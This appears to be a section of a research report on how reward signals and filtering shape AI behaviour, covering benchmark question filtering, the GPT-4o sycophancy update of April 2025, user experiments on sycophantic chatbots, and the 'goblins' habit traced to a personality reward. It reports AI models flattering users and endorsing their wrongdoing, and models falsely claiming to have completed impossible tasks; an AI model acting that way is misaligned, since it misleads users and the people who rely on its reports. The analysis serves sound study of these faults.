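Repeated attempts help to rule out luck. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, GPT-6 Astra attempted 522 tasks three times each without the images or videos. It passed 67 at least once, but only 4 all three times. A filter that discarded every task passed at least once would have removed 63 that the model also failed at least once.

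A stricter filter removes more flawed questions but also discards more sound ones. *CodecCap* (2026) discards a question about a video if either of two text-only models answers it correctly. If both models were guessing independently among four options, this rule would discard 44% of sound questions. Discarding a question only after three correct answers in three attempts would reduce that to about 2%, but a question with a clue that leads the model to the right option 80% of the time would then survive about half the time.

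A blind test also tends to keep questions with a wrong answer key, so *CodecCap* follows it with a test in which three models answer with access to the video. It keeps a question if at least two models choose the listed answer and removes it if all three agree on a different one. Otherwise, the models check the listed answer against the video.

### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a model writes 100 questions, 50 of which are guessable. A filter removes 80% of the guessable questions and wrongly discards 10% of the others.

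| | Written | Discarded | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessable | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Not guessable | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| **Total** | 100 | 45 | 55 |

Of the 55 questions left, 10 (18%) are still guessable, down from 50% before filtering. The result also depends on how many guessable questions the writer produces. If 90 of the original 100 were guessable, the same filter would keep 27 questions, and two-thirds of those would be guessable.

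If a developer needs one question per text, the model can write four drafts and the developer can keep the first that passes the filter. If the drafts are independent, at least one passes for 96% of texts, but 18% of the chosen questions are still guessable. But drafts about the same text are unlikely to be independent. Every question about a famous event may be guessable, for example, so the filter could leave some texts with no questions.

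A second filter with the same accuracy would cut the guessable share from 18% to about 5%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's. Reusing the same tester would help much less, because the guessable questions that survived are mostly ones it can't guess.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how large this problem can be. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options for 11,990 questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges, in eight random orders, and discarded the questions it got right at least five times. Given only the options for the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20%, below the 25% expected by chance, and GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

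Most of the 18 other models Ovcharov tested stayed close to chance after a correction for their tendency to favour certain answer positions. The filter therefore worked against many models but not the strongest, though GPT-5.6's success may not matter for a reading test meant for people. Ovcharov also tried rewriting the wrong options, which lowered accuracy to 17% but introduced a new flaw, because someone could beat chance by avoiding the options that look right.

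Fine-tuning on filtered questions can also teach a model to guess. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, removed video questions that a model answered correctly without the video in all three attempts, then fine-tuned the model on the rest. On new questions filtered the same way, its accuracy without the video rose from 19% to 50%. The remaining questions evidently contained patterns that the original model couldn't use but could learn. This matters for data like OmniReasoner's, though the study used supervised fine-tuning on questions built from fixed templates, where such patterns may be unusually common.

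### Cost compared with retraining

Revision and filtering need no training run, but they require extra computation for every output. To get 1,000 questions through the filter in the table, the model must write about 1,820, and three blind attempts at each add about 5,450 short answers. The MCQG-SRefine loop adds up to 12 steps per question after the first draft.

Retraining costs more than filtering at the start but little per output afterwards. Chen and colleagues used about 480 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train their 7-billion-parameter video model, which would cost $1,440 at an assumed $3 an hour. If filtering added one cent to the cost of each accepted question, a training run of that size would recover its cost only after 144,000 questions, not counting the cost of feedback and failed attempts. Filtering is therefore cheaper for a teacher or a small publisher, but a company that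 generates millions of questions might reasonably choose training.

A developer who retrains still needs the blind test to supply the reward and check the result, and can keep using it as a filter. If training cut the share of guessable questions from 50% to 30%, the filter would keep 69 of every 100 questions instead of 55, and about 9% of the kept questions would be guessable instead of 18%.

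## Evidence from deployed systems and their users

A company that runs a popular assistant can train on real users' reactions and then watch how millions of people use the result, which no laboratory experiment reproduces. But it is hard to learn about causes from the companies' own accounts, because developers withhold most details of their training, usually change several things in one release, and choose which figures to publish. Experiments on users fill part of the gap, because researchers can vary the answers and keep everything else the same.

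### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update was meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective, and that OpenAI had relied too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes involving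 the model's memory of users and fresher data.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a sycophantic answer's total reward is 0.25 points below an honest one's, and three changes each narrow the gap by 0.1. After any two changes, the honest answer still leads by 0.05, but after all three, the sycophantic answer leads by 0.05 and training begins to favour it. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal this reversal.

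OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Results generally looked good, both in offline tests on fixed sets of prompts and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No test required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk. The company launched the update despite the testers' unease because users had liked it.

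By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), and the next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It also planned to let some users opt in to trying new versions early.

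The update was not an attempt to reduce sycophancy, but the three tests from the start of this report still help to explain what went wrong:

- **Did the signal register the fault?** A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the signal does register many faults. On sycophancy, it sometimes pointed the wrong way.
- **Was there an independent measure?** The A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much people used the model. The first of these was the same kind of data as the new reward, so a good result partly confirmed that training had raised what it was meant to raise.
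- **Did anything else get worse?** Sycophancy did, and no release test measured it.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible but unproven. OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not report results for a version trained without the thumbs signal, so it is unknown how much the signal contributed to the problem.

### How people rate agreement

Experiments make it easier to test whether users prefer sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had said yes. Eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

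In an example from the study that The Decoder describes, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

The 51% figure comes from posts selected because people had condemned them, so a model's mistakes could only show up as leniency. Testing the models on posts where the community had sided with the poster would show whether they also condemn people wrongly. But the models were also lenient on a separate set of statements about problematic actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. When they took a clear position, they endorsed the action 47% of the time.

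The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four dilemmas and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The approving replies were GPT-4o's own. For the disapproving ones, GPT-4o rewrote its replies in the same style to follow the arguments of the human verdict. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

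The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version compared with the other one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Participants' answers | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I am willing to repair things | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The response was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
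| I would use this source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise or change, and they trusted the source of those replies more. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not.

Replies in a neutral tone affected people's judgement about as much as warm, chatty ones. Participants rated a reply lower when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it was no less persuasive. People who saw the adviser as more objective were affected more strongly, and participants often called the sycophantic chatbots "objective" or "fair".

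The main weakness of the live experiment is that it compared two one-sided chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues give the chatbots' instructions in the 2025 preprint, which has the same title. One had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Neither was a tactful adviser who weighed both sides, so some of the difference may come from people losing confidence or taking offence when a chatbot condemned them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiment also did not establish who was in the wrong, so feeling more justified was not always a mistake. The sycophantic chatbot was realistic in that it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

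### What this means for training on ratings

The sycophantic chatbot's average rating was 0.46 points higher than the other chatbot's on a seven-point scale. The published confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen rating of the sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the other about 59% of the time.

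Suppose a reward model learned exactly this preference and developers trained on nothing else. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 59% win rate corresponds to a score difference of about 0.37. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution multiplies the odds of a sycophantic answer by $e^{3.7}$, or about 40. A model that starts with one sycophantic answer for every 40 honest ones would end up with about as many of each. Real developers combine many signals, and honest answers are usually gentler than the condemning chatbot's, so the actual effect should be smaller, but training can still turn a mild preference among users into a strong tendency in the model.

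Collecting more ratings would not remove a preference that users share. A similar problem arises in preference datasets and in the experiment where training made wrong answers more convincing. Here, a user rating advice about their own quarrel also has a stake in the answer, unlike a paid labeller judging an answer about someone else's.

After the April episode, OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could help if bad advice eventually disappoints people. But participants in all three experiments also said they would be more likely to return to the sycophantic source, so a developer who measured satisfaction by return visits could reward sycophancy again. The experiments did not follow participants for months, and intentions stated minutes after one conversation are only weak evidence of what people do over that time.

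Users' reactions are still useful for finding faults, because a developer can investigate a complaint without adding it to the reward. OpenAI recognised the April problem partly from user feedback, within two days of completing the release. Some users complained about the flattery even though the average rating in the A/B test had been good.

### Training against sycophancy

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored responses from GPT-5, its next major model, for sycophancy on conversations like those in real use, and made those scores part of the reward to train the model to be less sycophantic.

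On a fixed set of prompts that could provoke sycophancy, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast version and 0.040 for its reasoning version. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses from the fast version were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The comparison was with the latest GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn, so the improvement goes beyond undoing the April update.

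This is much better evidence than a rise in approval, because OpenAI measured the target defect in real conversations. But the card doesn't specify whether the same grader supplied the reward and scored the results. If so, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of sycophancy that this grader detects, and the A/B test would miss the rest even though its conversations were new. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the new reward.

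The card also does not report whether GPT-5 became too critical. Anthropic checked for this in 2026 when it compared Claude Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic and hallucinated markedly less, but it gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. If Anthropic had measured only sycophancy, it could have missed that change or even mistaken it for progress.

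Newgas, a commentator on LessWrong, notes that many people complained after the launch of GPT-5, the less sycophantic model, and asked for the old one back. But Newgas thinks much of the anger came from tighter usage limits and weaker models, so the complaints are poor evidence about sycophancy.

For a later update, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress and guide people towards support from others. It reports that responses that fell short of its desired behaviour became 65–80% less common. The accompanying safety tests compare versions of the default model released seven weeks apart, on 15 August and 3 October 2025, so the two probably differ in fewer unrelated ways than GPT-4o and GPT-5 do. However, OpenAI defined the desired behaviour and published the result itself.

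### Unsupported claims

Developers have also published figures on false statements, which can be checked against outside facts. To make GPT-5's reasoning version more honest about failure, OpenAI gave it tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. Some coding tasks had an obstacle it couldn't remove, some search tools were broken, and some requests lacked something essential, such as an image. The table compares how often this model and OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave deceptive answers in similar tests.

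| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These large improvements came on tests that closely resemble the training. On AbstentionBench, an outside set of questions that have no proper answer, the model recognised 53% of the cases where it should decline, compared with 44% for o3, so the share it missed fell by only about a sixth. The measures aren't strictly comparable, but we would expect this pattern if the training carried over only partly to unfamiliar cases.

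GPT-5's small reasoning model made fewer false statements than OpenAI's earlier o4-mini, mainly because it answered fewer questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. The GPT-5 model answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and left about half unanswered. For most purposes, this is an improvement. It also shows that o4-mini had been guessing on many questions, which right-or-wrong grading encourages.

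Measured improvement in factual accuracy can differ considerably depending on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each response.

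Longer responses can offset a lower error rate per claim. For example, if a response makes 10 independent claims and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 40% of responses contain at least one error. If the chance falls to 4% but responses make 12 claims, about 39% do. The medical model trained on rubrics had a similar problem with its longer answers.

Length can also raise a score without making answers more useful. GPT-5.1 had the highest raw HealthBench score of the five models OpenAI compared, at 64.2, and its answers averaged about 4,200 characters. After OpenAI subtracted points for length beyond 2,000 characters, its score was 50.9, the lowest of the five.

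Conversations that users have flagged are a demanding test, but they aren't representative, because errors that nobody notices don't get flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors on such conversations than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is much less likely to repeat the specific error the user had flagged. This is good evidence about mistakes that users can spot. To learn about the others, a developer has to check claims that nobody complained about, as OpenAI did for GPT-5 with a grader that could search the web. On ordinary ChatGPT prompts, that grader found 26% fewer errors per claim in GPT-5's fast version than in GPT-4o. People who checked the grader's verdicts agreed with 75% of them, and OpenAI found that the grader was usually right when they disagreed.

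### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the most detailed public account of an unintended reward, which in this case caused a harmless fault. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After that model's launch, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175%. OpenAI traces the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select.

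The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", which is the comparison the covariance condition calls for. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

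OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses written without those instructions, since the same weights produce both kinds of response. Developers also reuse model outputs as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of these creatures in the examples for GPT-5.5. A habit can therefore pass to a new model that never receives the original reward.

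The evidence about the cause is stronger here than in the GPT-4o case, because anyone can count how often the word appears and OpenAI could examine the reward that favoured it. The most direct test would have been a second training run without that reward, but OpenAI did not report one.

Removing the habit took longer than finding its source. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures less often. That change removed the instructions that brought out the habit most strongly, but did not retrain the model. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, telling the model not to mention them.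 The account gives no counts for a model trained entirely after the fix.
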